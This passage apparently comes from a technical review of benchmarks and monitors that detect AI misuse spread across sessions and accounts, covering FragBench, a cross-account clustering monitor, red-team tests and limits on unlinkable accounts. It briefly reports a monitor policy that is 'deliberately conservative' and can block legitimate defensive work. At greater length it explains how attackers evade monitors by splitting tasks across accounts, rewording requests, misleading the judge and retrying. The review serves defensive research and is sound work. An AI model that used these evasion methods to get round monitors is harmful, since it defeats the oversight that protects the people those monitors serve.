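The resulting logs record each tool the agent used, such as a file reader, and what the tool returned. The detectors treat these events as points in a graph, with links between events that follow each other, belong to the same session, or mention the same file or address. Mehta and colleagues trained four graph neural networks, which learn from both the events and their links, and three simpler classifiers that received a summary of each event's neighbours.

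The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, the share of harmful events that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The graph networks scored between 0.94 and 0.96, and the simpler classifiers between 0.88 and 0.91. The single-prompt judge performed close to chance on the same attacks.

### What the F1 scores compare

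The judge performed close to chance because the researchers had rewritten the attacks until it accepted them. This is realistic if an attacker can test wording against a safeguard, but it means the judge's score doesn't estimate how well single-prompt filters work against attacks not tuned to beat them.

The selection also makes the comparison with the graph detectors uneven. The attacks were adapted only to the judge, and only the detectors were trained on examples from the dataset. A fairer baseline would be a single-prompt classifier trained on the same examples. Brown and colleagues included such a control, and training raised their classifier's AUC on decomposed prompts from 0.60 to 0.76.

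It's also unclear how much of the score depends on links between sessions. Most of the link types connect events within one session, and even the simpler classifiers received information about neighbouring events, along with details such as the size of each request and response. Retraining the detectors without the links between sessions would show how much they contribute.

The harmless data is a bigger concern because a classifier could score well just by telling real logs from invented ones. The attack logs came from agents using real tools in an isolated environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harmless logs, including the requests, tool calls and results, and nobody ran the tool calls.

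This kind of problem appeared during construction, when each harmless chain in the first version had only one fragment and attacks had between 4 and 16. Anything longer than one fragment was an attack, so the classes were almost trivial to separate. Mehta and colleagues replaced the harmless chains with longer ones, but most of these had 8 fragments and the rest had between 7 and 14, so a chain of 5 or 16 fragments could still only be an attack. The researchers also lengthened the invented file contents after finding that they were much shorter than the real ones.

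They acknowledge that other differences may remain and leave a full audit to future work. One useful check would be to run some harmless tasks through the same environment as the attacks. If the detectors flagged those logs much more often than the written ones, they would have learned to recognise how the logs were made. Training a classifier on log length and response size alone would also show how well it could classify logs without any information about harm.

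### The campaign as the independent unit

FragBench's runs produced about 649,000 events, but from only 24 campaigns. Events in one campaign share a goal, a sequence of steps and often the same wording, so a detector that recognises one variation of a campaign will probably recognise the next 50. Those 50 successes are weak evidence of how it would handle a campaign it has never seen.

Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this problem. Suppose a test has *N* requests, with *m* from each user, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the results for two requests from the same user. The effective sample size is

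$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With *ρ* = 0, every request is an independent piece of evidence. With *ρ* = 1, all of a user's requests give the same result, so the effective sample size is the number of users. For 1,000 requests from 50 users, with a correlation of 0.3, it is

$$\frac{1000}{1+19\times0.3}\approx149.$$

If a detector classifies 90% of the 1,000 requests correctly, treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. With an effective sample of 149, the margin is about 4.8 points. Adding more requests from the same users barely narrows the margin, as the table shows for the same correlation.

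| Users | Requests per user | Total requests | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 769 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 50 users and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 167. FragBench has 2,400 variations of 24 campaigns. If the correlation between variations of one campaign were also 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 78 independent variations. The true correlation could be higher, since many variations differ only in names and addresses.

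The campaign is also the natural unit in practice, because a service's operators want to know whether they stopped an attacker, and an attacker may need only one campaign to succeed. If several users work on the same campaign, their results are related, so even counting each user once would overstate the evidence.

Event-level scores can hide how many campaigns a detector catches. If all campaigns are the same length, a detector that flags a tenth of the events in every campaign has the same 10% recall per event as one that flags every event in a tenth of the campaigns. The first raises at least one flag in every campaign, while the second misses nine campaigns out of ten. Averages over events also give the most weight to the longest campaigns.

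The same problem affects harmless users. On FragBench's smallest campaign, the best graph network classified 94.7% of events correctly but had an F1 of only 0.06. Nearly all the events in that comparison were harmless, so the detector must have flagged about 5% of them, and these false alarms far outnumbered the campaign's few harmful events. The overall F1 of 0.96 is much higher because it pools the harmful events from all 24 campaigns.

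FragBench's method scores a chain of events by its most suspicious event. At a 5% error rate per event, a harmless chain of 40 events would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. If the errors were concentrated in a few chains, most users would have none. The event-level F1 is the same in both cases, so a service deciding whether to suspend accounts needs the false-positive rate per account.

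### Keeping each user on one side of a split

Researchers usually train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on another. If they divide the requests at random, the same user can appear in both parts. Suppose an attacker keeps all their files in a folder with an unusual name. A detector could learn that name from the attacker's training requests and recognise it in their test requests, without learning anything about attacks. It would score well on the test but fail to detect a new attacker.

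To prevent this, all of a user's requests have to stay on one side of the split. If one actor has several accounts, those accounts should stay together too. The same rule applies to the data researchers use to set a threshold or choose between models.

Mehta and colleagues put 70% of their samples in the training set and 30% in the test set, and kept all the events from each sample together. This prevents the most direct kind of leak, where events from one sample end up in both sets. But the samples appear to be individual runs, so variations of one campaign could still end up in both. The F1 scores would then measure how well a detector recognises new versions of known campaigns. That is useful, since real attackers reuse their methods, but it is easier than recognising a new campaign.

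Testing the harder task would not require new data. Researchers could train on 23 campaigns, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each campaign. The spread of the 24 results would also reflect the uncertainty more accurately than a margin calculated from hundreds of thousands of events.

Brown and colleagues trained their detectors on 20% of the prompts. Several prompts come from each original question. If prompts from the same question appeared in both the training and test sets, the detectors could have learned the subjects of particular questions. Keeping all prompts from a question in the same set would prevent this, but with only 50 biology questions, the test set would be small.

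### Given groups, fixed users and missing penalties

All three benchmarks supply information that a real service would have to work out. Brown and colleagues' detector knows which prompts belong to each user, and CSTM-Bench's readers receive one complete scenario at a time. Isak and Dressman likewise assume that the attacker uses one account. In practice, an attacker may divide a campaign among accounts that the service has not linked, and everyone in an office may share one account.

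FragBench comes closest to testing this, because its method joins events into chains by looking for shared files, addresses and similar wording. But the published scores are for single events, so they don't measure how often the chains matched the real campaigns or combined events from unrelated users.

Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes an attacker time and money and may itself look unusual. Both claims are plausible, but their benchmark doesn't assign a price to accounts or include any switching. Some of the same researchers later worked on a monitor that reads requests from several accounts together.

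The users in these benchmarks also don't react to the detector. CSTM-Bench and FragBench include attackers who adapt, but only while the researchers are building the dataset, and only against a judge that reads one session or prompt. The requests are fixed once the test begins, as in any replay test. Isak and Dressman's copied sessions imitate one way of evading a memory, but they are also prepared in advance.

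For the same reason, penalties have no effect on the results. In a CSTM-Bench attack with four harmful messages spread over 25 sessions, an account ban after the second harmful message would force the attacker to start again from another account, perhaps losing some of the earlier work. A ban after the last message would not stop that attack, though it could prevent the next one. The benchmark gives the detector the same credit in both cases.

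The benchmark also doesn't measure the effect of a false alarm. The memory reader flagged three of the 28 harmless scenarios. A company might accept that rate if each flag led to a brief human review. If each led to an immediate ban, about one harmless user in nine would lose access, assuming that real users behaved like those in the benchmark. Many would complain or leave, and some would open new accounts, making them harder to tell apart from banned attackers.

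## Simulated traffic and live testing of a monitor that spans accounts

The benchmarks in the previous section give a detector requests from one user or one campaign at a time. A deployed service receives all users' requests mixed together, most of them harmless, and has to find the campaigns itself. The per-user buffer that Brown and colleagues tested needs a stable identity for each user. In 2026, some of the same researchers tested a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts. They mixed cyberattack campaigns into simulated traffic and had six people attack a running copy of the monitor for two months.

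### How the monitor works

A standard monitor scores one session at a time. The cross-account monitor does this too, but adds a shared memory that groups requests by meaning. It handles a new request as follows:

1. A model gives the request a suspicion score, based on its own session.
2. An embedding model converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor compares those numbers with the centre of each existing cluster of similar requests and assigns the request to the closest ones.
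4. Each cluster accumulates suspicion and keeps its most suspicious transcripts, labelled with their scores and session IDs.
5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a language model reads a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious transcripts, which may come from many accounts. It then allows or denies the request.

Suppose four accounts each send one request that scores 0.4. A standard monitor that acts only on scores above 0.7 would allow all four. If the requests are about the same target, the cross-account monitor may put them in one cluster, and the fourth request could push the cluster over its threshold. The language model would then read all four together.

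The history *h* now includes other accounts' requests. The monitor can use them without account linkage, that is, without working out who owns which account. But strangers can send similar requests, so a harmless user may be denied an answer because of what other people sent. A campaign whose parts cover different subjects can also be split across several clusters.

To address some of these risks, the language model's instructions tell it to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within a single session, and not to deny a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities or security competitions. The designers warn that the policy is still deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive work.

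Most requests never reach the language model, and the designers report negligible added delay for about 99% of traffic. Sorting requests takes little computation because the monitor doesn't rebuild its clusters each time. With 1,000 clusters, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of clusters would take about 500,000.

### Campaigns mixed into harmless traffic

The harmful campaigns in the test were attempts at hard cybersecurity exercises. A supervising model divided each exercise among worker models, none of which was given the whole objective. A standard monitor caught this kind of attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

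The designers also tested whether dividing the work helped the attacker. A weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it could delegate to up to ten GPT-5.2 workers. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, gained little, solving 90% alone and 90% to 100% with workers. As in Brown and colleagues' earlier work, the benefit of access to a strong model depends on what the attacker already has.

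The researchers then added 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. Campaign recall is the share of campaigns that the monitor flags.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaign recall | False-positive rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Per-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Per-session | 55% | 1.47% |
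| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-session | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ranges cover several threshold settings. At the lower ratio, the cross-account setting with a 2.35% false-positive rate caught at least 81.1% of campaigns, so it beat the per-session monitor on both measures. At the higher ratio, the shared memory raised recall by about 11 percentage points at the same false-positive rate. To catch 85% of campaigns, the per-session monitor had to flag more than twice as many harmless conversations as the cross-account monitor.

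This is more direct evidence for history-dependent safeguards than the grouped benchmarks provide, because the monitor had to find related requests in mixed traffic. The designers report that its advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large. It works best when attack fragments resemble one another.

Campaign recall does not measure the share of otherwise successful attacks that the monitor prevents. Many of the weaker supervisor's campaigns would have failed without the monitor, and a flag can come after the attacker has what they need.

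### Time to detection

The researchers therefore also measured time to detection, counted in attacker turns. This time is zero if the monitor denies the first harmful turn, and the full length of the agent's run if the monitor never flags the campaign.

Missed campaigns need a detection time because leaving them out of the average can make a poor monitor look fast. Suppose there are ten campaigns of 40 steps each. Monitor A flags two of them after two steps and misses the other eight. Monitor B flags the same two after two steps and the other eight after 20. The average over the campaigns each monitor flagged is 2 steps for A and 16.4 for B, even though B was never slower than A. If each missed campaign counts as 40 steps, the averages are 32.4 for A and 16.4 for B.

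If campaigns differ in length, using the length of the run as the detection time for missed campaigns can make a miss look better than a detection. A missed campaign that succeeds in five steps gets a time of 5, while a 40-step campaign caught after 20 steps gets a time of 20. A curve showing the share of campaigns still undetected after each step would avoid this, since a missed campaign would continue to count as undetected.

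With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the cross-account monitor's summary figure for time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps at 85.0% recall, compared with 37.2 steps at 68.3% recall for the per-session monitor. Some of this roughly 30% reduction may come from campaigns that the per-session monitor missed, which were counted at full length, so it doesn't mean that the cross-account monitor caught each campaign 30% sooner. Comparing times only for campaigns that both monitors caught would separate the effect of faster detection from that of fewer missed campaigns.

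### What the false-positive rates mean at scale

Even a false-positive rate of 1.47% produces 14,700 flags on a million harmless conversations. At five minutes each, a person would need 1,225 hours to review them. The 4.30% setting would produce 43,000 flags, and a per-session monitor with the same recall would produce 90,100.

Suppose the million harmless conversations arrive alongside 100 campaigns, and the rates from the test still apply. If each monitor flags 1.47% of harmless conversations, the cross-account monitor would catch about 66 campaigns and the per-session monitor 55. Moving the cross-account monitor to its 4.30% setting would catch about 19 more campaigns but add 28,300 false flags, nearly 1,500 for each additional campaign.

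These figures do not give the monitor's precision, because recall counts campaigns and the false-positive rate counts conversations. To combine them, a tester also needs *v*, the average number of attack conversations that the monitor flags in each campaign it catches. With *C* campaigns, campaign recall *R*, *N* harmless conversations and a false-positive rate *f*, precision per conversation is

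$$\frac{CRv}{CRv+Nf}.$$

In the example, precision is about 0.4% if each caught campaign produces one flagged conversation, and about 4.3% if it produces ten. Most flags are wrong in either case, but finding each real attack takes much more review in the first.

The calculation is simpler when both rates use the same unit. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read an agent's finished session for signs that someone had hijacked it through prompt injection. If *π* is the share of sessions that are attacks, then

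$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of attacked sessions flagged and FPR the share of harmless sessions flagged. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879, which looks respectable. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their benchmark because it depends on how common harmful cases are. By these standards, a test with two traffic ratios is unusually informative, but attacks still make up about 9% of conversations at one ratio and 1% at the other, and the share on a real service is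 probably much lower.

For a detector that reads one session at a time, researchers can put a lower base rate into the formula without running a new test, as long as the harmless and harmful sessions stay the same. This doesn't work for the cross-account monitor because its decision on one request depends on what else is in the cluster, so a change in the traffic mix can change both recall and the false-positive rate. Catching 85% of campaigns required a 4.30% false-positive rate at the 100-to-1 ratio, while at 10-to-1 the monitor reached similar recall with 3.09% or less. The figure of 14,700 flags therefore only illustrates scale. Forecasting the number of flags for a service where one conversation in 100,000 is harmful would require a test at that ratio.

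The number of users affected again depends on how evenly the false flags are spread. If a few security researchers received most of them, those researchers might find the service unusable. OpenAI says its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research and may temporarily limit access to a model during a review.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

In the second test, six people tried to get past successive versions of the monitor. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Their targets were security exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve and weaker models generally could not. A dashboard showed them the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, whereas real attackers would normally see only whether the service answered. The six people could also open new sessions or clear the monitor's memory at any time.

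The exercise exposed two failures that a test of single sessions could not have found. Changes in wording could split one campaign across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The monitor also kept ambiguous examples in memory for too long, so it kept treating later requests as suspicious and produced many false positives. The designers then matched each request to a group of related clusters, removed duplicate transcripts, and gave the language model only the most suspicious evidence.

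Some testers tried to mislead the language model through the text of the stored transcripts. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation.

These rates are less certain than they would be if the sessions were independent. Six people produced all the sessions, about 500 each, and a tester who finds a promising approach will reuse it. If the correlation between one tester's sessions were only 0.1, the 2,985 sessions would be equivalent to about 59 independent ones, by the formula from the previous section. The monitor also changed during the two months, so a combined rate may not describe any single version.

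The designers built the monitor to catch attacks spread across several accounts, and were surprised that it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Testers reused variations of the same jailbreak, sometimes under new user IDs, and these fell into the same clusters. A failed attempt therefore left evidence that could make the next one easier to catch, which doesn't happen in most tests that allow repeated attempts.

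The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate was higher for histories of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) than for shorter ones, but it did not keep rising beyond 8,000 tokens. The same pattern appeared for distributed attacks and for jailbreaks.

This supports the case for memory that outlasts a session, but the monitor's design may explain part of the pattern. Its instructions tell the language model to give repetition within a session less weight than evidence from several sessions, and the model receives shortened transcripts, so a very long conversation may add little evidence. Rerunning the same logs with neutral instructions would show how much of the difference comes from the attacks. The exercise also included no ordinary users, so it can't show how many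 more false positives came with the extra detections.

### What counts as harmless traffic

The harmless conversations in the simulation came from public records of chats and agent runs. These records contain plenty of programming, but they may contain little of the work that looks most like an attack. Anthropic classes penetration testing (breaking into a client's system to find its weaknesses) and exploit development as high-risk activities that are also everyday security work. It distinguishes legitimate from harmful cases by who is doing the work and with what authorisation, but a transcript does not necessarily show either.

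Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detector with attacks held at 2% of sessions, varying only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, or roughly 25 to 8 false alerts for each true one. A service used by many security firms could therefore have a much higher false-positive rate than a simulation based on general programming, even with the same monitor and the same share of attackers.

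The harmful campaigns in the simulation came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. These exercises are convenient because a tester can check automatically whether an attack worked, and nobody gets hurt. But people also solve them to learn, so flagging a student's requests would be a false positive on a live service, even though flagging the same requests counts as a correct detection in the simulation. Criminals also have to choose real victims, wait for opportunities and deal with defenders, so their campaigns may be slower and less repetitive than the simulated ones.

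Harmless users who act in groups can also resemble a campaign. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested cross-account monitors on real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with each anonymised IP address standing in for an account. The simulated attackers used 50 accounts to collect a model's answers for training another model. Each account sent no more questions than a typical user, so the monitor had to find a group of accounts whose combined questions were unusual.

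Khilar chose a design using earlier data, then ran it once on 17 later weeks. Three detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of tests. On the earlier data, monitors that looked at one account at a time had caught almost none. These results, which used real harmless traffic, support the idea that reading across accounts reveals things that reading each account separately does not.

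Harmless groups were the main difficulty. Hundreds of students can send the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company may send similar prompts from several accounts. One detector caught the simple campaign in 86% of weeks, but it also raised an alarm in 87% to 88% of weeks in which a few harmless accounts were running a standard mathematics test on the model. It detected coordination but did not identify its purpose. Coordination among ordinary users also roughly doubled between two periods of the collection, so a threshold set in one period may not suit the next.

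Attackers also made up a large share of the monitored accounts in these tests, from 14% to 50%. When Khilar lowered that share to 2.5% or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms within its limit. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05%. The cross-account cyber monitor might do better, because it reads the content of suspicious transcripts and looks for a different kind of misuse, but Khilar's result is a reason not to assume that performance at 1% will carry over to much lower rates.

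Khilar treats the week as the independent unit. One detector raised no false alarms in 960 groups of accounts, but these came from only 24 weeks, so the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 12%, not the 0.3% that 960 independent groups would give. Simulated traffic has the same weakness if it draws thousands of conversations from a few public collections.

A provider could get better figures by running a monitor on its live traffic without letting it block anyone, a method known as shadow deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used it for Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 items in a million, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The comparison with 14,700 is loose because the classifiers judge one exchange at a time, in a field where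 fewer people have an everyday reason to ask similar questions. But it shows that a false-positive rate measured on simulated traffic may be far from what a provider accepts in production.

Shadow deployment of the cross-account monitor would test it on the real mix of harmless requests and at a realistic base rate. Staff would still have to check a sample of the flags. They would also have to check some unflagged traffic, because a campaign the monitor missed would not appear in its logs.

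### Accounts without a price

In both tests of the cross-account monitor, new identities were free for the attacker. Testers in the two-month exercise could create user IDs at will, and the 1,159 IDs averaged about 2.6 sessions each. This is a demanding test of a monitor that groups requests by meaning, because the monitor has to work when the IDs change. It doesn't measure how much a ban would slow someone who had to buy or verify each account. Accounts are clearly not scarce, since Anthropic banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, though that total covers every kind of violation.

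The monitor also only allows or denies each request. A service could use its flags to suspend accounts or call in a human reviewer, but the published detection rates don't include the effects of those steps. As in a replay test, the harmless users can't react to a denial either. A real user wrongly denied an answer might rephrase the question, which would add another suspicious-looking request to the cluster.

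Finally, the monitor depends on attack requests looking more suspicious, or more alike, than the harmless requests around them. Sun and colleagues adapted its clustering design to a setting where ordinary users ask for the same things as the attacker and the service can't link the attacker's identities. The adapted version stopped none of the attacks within their limits on false blocks.

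## Theory and replay tests when accounts cannot be linked

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proved limits on how well a monitor that reads across accounts could do if it understood every request perfectly but couldn't tell who would combine the answers. They then replayed attacks against ten policies to see how actual safeguards compare with those limits.

### Who combines the answers

The model groups requests in two ways. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect to each other, usually because they come from one account or from accounts it has linked. An access coalition is a person or team that can pool all the answers it receives. One coalition can use several accounts that the service can't link, and several coalitions can use one account, as when an office shares a login.

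The theory covers decomposition attacks on tasks that the service refuses when asked directly and that the attacker's own model can't complete alone. Sun and colleagues use the term "operation" for the part of a task that each request supplies. An attack succeeds when one coalition holds the answers for every operation in the task.

The theory assumes a service with unlimited computing power and more information than any real service has. It has access to every past request, the exact groups it can link, and the operation each request supplies. It lacks only information about who shares answers with whom. A limit that holds for this ideal service also holds for any real service that relies on the same kind of evidence.

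### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose three accounts each request a different operation, A, B or C, of a harmful task. In one world, a single person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who each have an ordinary reason to ask and never share anything. The service's log is identical in both worlds, including the wording, account and time of each request.

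A safeguard that works from the log must act the same way in both worlds, because *h* and *x* in *d*(*h*, *x*) are the same. If it allows all three requests, an attack succeeds in the first world and three people get useful answers in the second.

An evaluator who has only the log can't tell whether an attack succeeded either, because attackers combine the answers outside the service. If the safeguard blocked everything, the evaluator would know that no attack had succeeded, but not whether anyone had attempted one. To measure an attack success rate, the evaluator needs to know who combined the answers, which usually means staging the attacks.

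Further analysis of the same requests doesn't help. Classifier scores, summaries, draft answers and the model's internal activations are all computed from the log, so they match in both worlds too. The argument doesn't apply to evidence from outside the log, such as an identity document or a report from another company, because that evidence could differ between the worlds.

The argument proves that some logs are ambiguous, but not that most are. If almost nobody has an ordinary reason to request operation B, a service that receives requests for A, B and C close together can reasonably suspect an attack. How much harm it does by acting on that suspicion depends on how many innocent users send the same requests.

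### The limit with one attempt

A matched harmless request asks for the same operation as one of the attacker's requests, but its sender doesn't combine the answer with the rest of the task. Suppose harmless users send three matched requests for A, five for B and ten for C. Blocking any one of the attacker's requests stops the task, and targeting A affects the fewest harmless requests. The service can't distinguish the attacker's request for A from the three harmless ones, so if it blocks the attacker's with probability *r*, it also blocks the harmless ones with probability *r* on average. Stopping the attack half the time therefore means blocking an average of 1.5 harmless requests.

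Over a whole set of tasks, the lowest attack success rate the service can achieve is

$$\text{success}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right),$$

where *B* is the expected number of matched harmless requests that the service blocks during a campaign, and *D* is the fewest it must block to stop every task. Success here is the rate for whichever task succeeds most often.

The result depends on these assumptions:

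- Attack and harmless requests for the same operation are indistinguishable. Given everything the service can see, each of them is equally likely to be the attacker's.
- The attacker fixes the requests, their order and the accounts in advance, and tries each operation once.
- Completing a task requires the service's answers for all its operations.
- Each matched request belongs to only one task, so blocking it never protects two tasks.
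- The service knows which operation is cheapest to block in each task and can make one random choice for the whole campaign.

The first assumption matters most. If attackers' requests were even slightly more suspicious than harmless ones, a service could target its blocks more accurately and do better than the formula's limit. The fourth assumption makes that limit somewhat pessimistic. In Sun and colleagues' data, stopping every task meant blocking 17.5% of matched harmless requests, but this fell to 13.4% when tasks shared 80% of their operations.

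The last assumption helps the service. The best policy in effect makes one random choice per campaign, either to block the cheapest operation in every task or to block nothing. If it made a separate random choice for each task, every task would still fail equally often, but an attacker who tried many tasks would be more likely to complete at least one.

Sun and colleagues' main set has 91 tasks with 365 operations in total. With one matched harmless request per operation, stopping every task means blocking one harmless request per task, so *D* is 91, or 24.9% of the 365 harmless requests. If the service may block only 1% of them, *B* is 3.65 and attacks succeed at least 96.0% of the time.

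These tasks have about four operations each, like the example in which a stateless filter blocked requests at random. That filter had to block about 16% of matching harmless requests to halve the attacker's success. The ideal service gets the same result by blocking 12.5%, because it concentrates its blocks on one operation per task. This is a fairly small improvement given how much more information the ideal service has.

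### The limit with retries

An attacker who can retry gets the answer unless the service blocks every attempt at some operation. Let *R* be the maximum number of attempts per operation, *β* the share of matched harmless requests that the service blocks, and *δ* the share it would have to block to stop every task when each user makes one attempt. The lowest achievable success rate is then

$$\text{success}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\beta}{\delta\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right).$$

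For the 91 tasks, *δ* is 91/365, or 0.249. With *β* = 0.01 and one attempt, the bracket equals 1 and the formula again gives 96.0%. With five attempts, the bracket equals 4.96, and the success rate is at least

$$1-\frac{0.01}{0.249\times4.96}\approx99.2\%.$$

This formula relies on the earlier assumptions about indistinguishable requests and separate tasks, and on two more. The first is that traffic follows a steady pattern over time. The second is that harmless users retry as the attacker does, until they get an answer or reach *R* blocks, and that the service still cannot tell them from the attacker after each block.

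The rise from 96.0% to 99.2% depends on counting every blocked request from a harmless user as a separate false positive. When harmless users get five attempts and 1% of their requests are blocked, only about 0.2% of them never get an answer. If the service instead let 1% of harmless users go without an answer, the limit would stay at 96.0% for any number of attempts, but with five attempts the service would have to block about 4.8% of their requests. A benchmark that reports a false-positive rate under retries therefore needs to specify whether it counts requests or users.

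Retrying also gives the attacker information. In simulations against ideal policies, an attacker that made one attempt per operation but had learned from earlier decisions reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never adjusted. Its only feedback was whether the service had allowed or blocked its requests. The service gets no comparable feedback, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an ordinary user.

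### When harmless users keep the same accounts

The limits are much less severe when harmless users return under the same accounts and attackers use new ones. A new account is then some evidence that the user is an attacker, even if the request looks ordinary.

Sun and colleagues tested a simple novelty rule. For one chosen operation in each task, the service blocks the first request from any account it hasn't seen before. If all the harmless requests for an operation come from one long-standing account, the rule blocks only the first of them, or one per task. That is 91 of the 11,393 matched harmless requests (0.80%), and the rule stops every one-attempt attack. If every harmless request comes from a new account, the rule gives the same protection but blocks 1,998 harmless requests (17.5%).

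The table applies the retry formula to these two extremes, with the service blocking 1% of matched harmless requests.

| Attempts per operation | Attack success, harmless users on stable accounts | Attack success, harmless users on new accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 98.9% |
| 16 | 92.1% | 99.6% |

Even with stable accounts, most of the protection is gone after five attempts. The service could still stop every task, but it would have to block about 3.9% of requests instead of 1%.

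Real services probably fall somewhere between the extremes. Sun and colleagues sampled 800 random ways of dividing the harmless requests among accounts. When the novelty rule blocked 1% of harmless requests and the attacker had one attempt, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 36% to 91%. Public data can't show which of these divisions is realistic. Most of the harmless requests the rule blocks would also come from new customers, so it would be a poor fit for a fast-growing service.

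### The replay test

The theory assumes the service recognizes operations perfectly. To test safeguards that have to read the requests, Sun and colleagues screened 491 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, of which 262 met their conditions. The main set contains the 91 tasks for which every operation had at least ten matched harmless requests. A harmless request counted as matched only if the model's answer to it passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The researchers also had 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from WildChat, for measuring false blocks on unrelated traffic.

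A safeguard might do well just by detecting differences in how the researchers produced the two kinds of request. To prevent this, they ran 64 rounds, changing which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's each time but keeping all the information available to the safeguard the same.

A policy could block at most 1% of matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The ten policies included a baseline with no defense and an "exact ledger" that was given the operation each request supplied. The other eight included a version of the cross-account monitor described above, from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), and a copy of a detector from *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for traffic without user identities.

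The table shows results for 21 test tasks with one attempt per operation. The researchers had chosen the thresholds on other tasks.

| Policy | Attack success per task | Matched harmless requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked | Within both caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 0.50% | Yes |
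| TwinGate copy | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Cross-account clusters | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% | Yes |
| Language model with task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% | No |
| Language model reading a list of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching to known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% | No |
| Exact ledger across all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | No |

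The best policy within both caps stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. For every policy that met the caps and blocked anything relevant, the results were consistent with blocking attack requests at the same rate as matched harmless ones.

The exact ledger shows why reading requests more accurately would not have been enough. It recorded every operation the service had supplied and blocked any request that would complete a task. With one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of matched harmless requests, because it added up answers given to unrelated people. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but attacks from new accounts always succeeded. A version given the identity of whoever combined the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

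Thresholds also transferred badly to new kinds of task. On 11 task families not used to train or calibrate the safeguards, the running-summary policy cut attack success to 2.5% but blocked 64.7% of matched harmless requests, about 100 times its earlier rate. Even when the researchers chose thresholds on these families, the best policy that blocked no more than 1% of matched harmless requests left attack success at 96.3%.

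Another test on the same families allowed retries. At the highest ratio of matched harmless requests to attack requests, about 11.6 to one, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time after one attempt and 100% after two against every policy within the caps. At a ratio of one to one, success against the running-summary policy was 39.8% after one attempt and 84.2% after five. How well these policies would protect a real service therefore depends heavily on how many ordinary users want the same things as the attacker, which nobody has measured.

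### How much the replay proves

The replay is better evidence about the exact ledger than about the language-model monitors. Every matched harmless request began with the same template text, and the four language-model judges read only the first 400 characters of each request. For 2,488 of the 2,491 harmless requests in the main test, those characters were all template text. All four judges also used a small, 2-billion-parameter model. A stronger model that read whole requests might do better, although the theoretical limits would still apply wherever their assumptions hold.

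During calibration, the researchers found no useful threshold within the caps for the version of the monitor used on the cross-account clusters, so they set one that no score could reach. The 100% attack success rate therefore comes from a monitor that was in effect switched off, and doesn't contradict the original monitor's results on its own traffic. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* acknowledges that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and partly complete a task.

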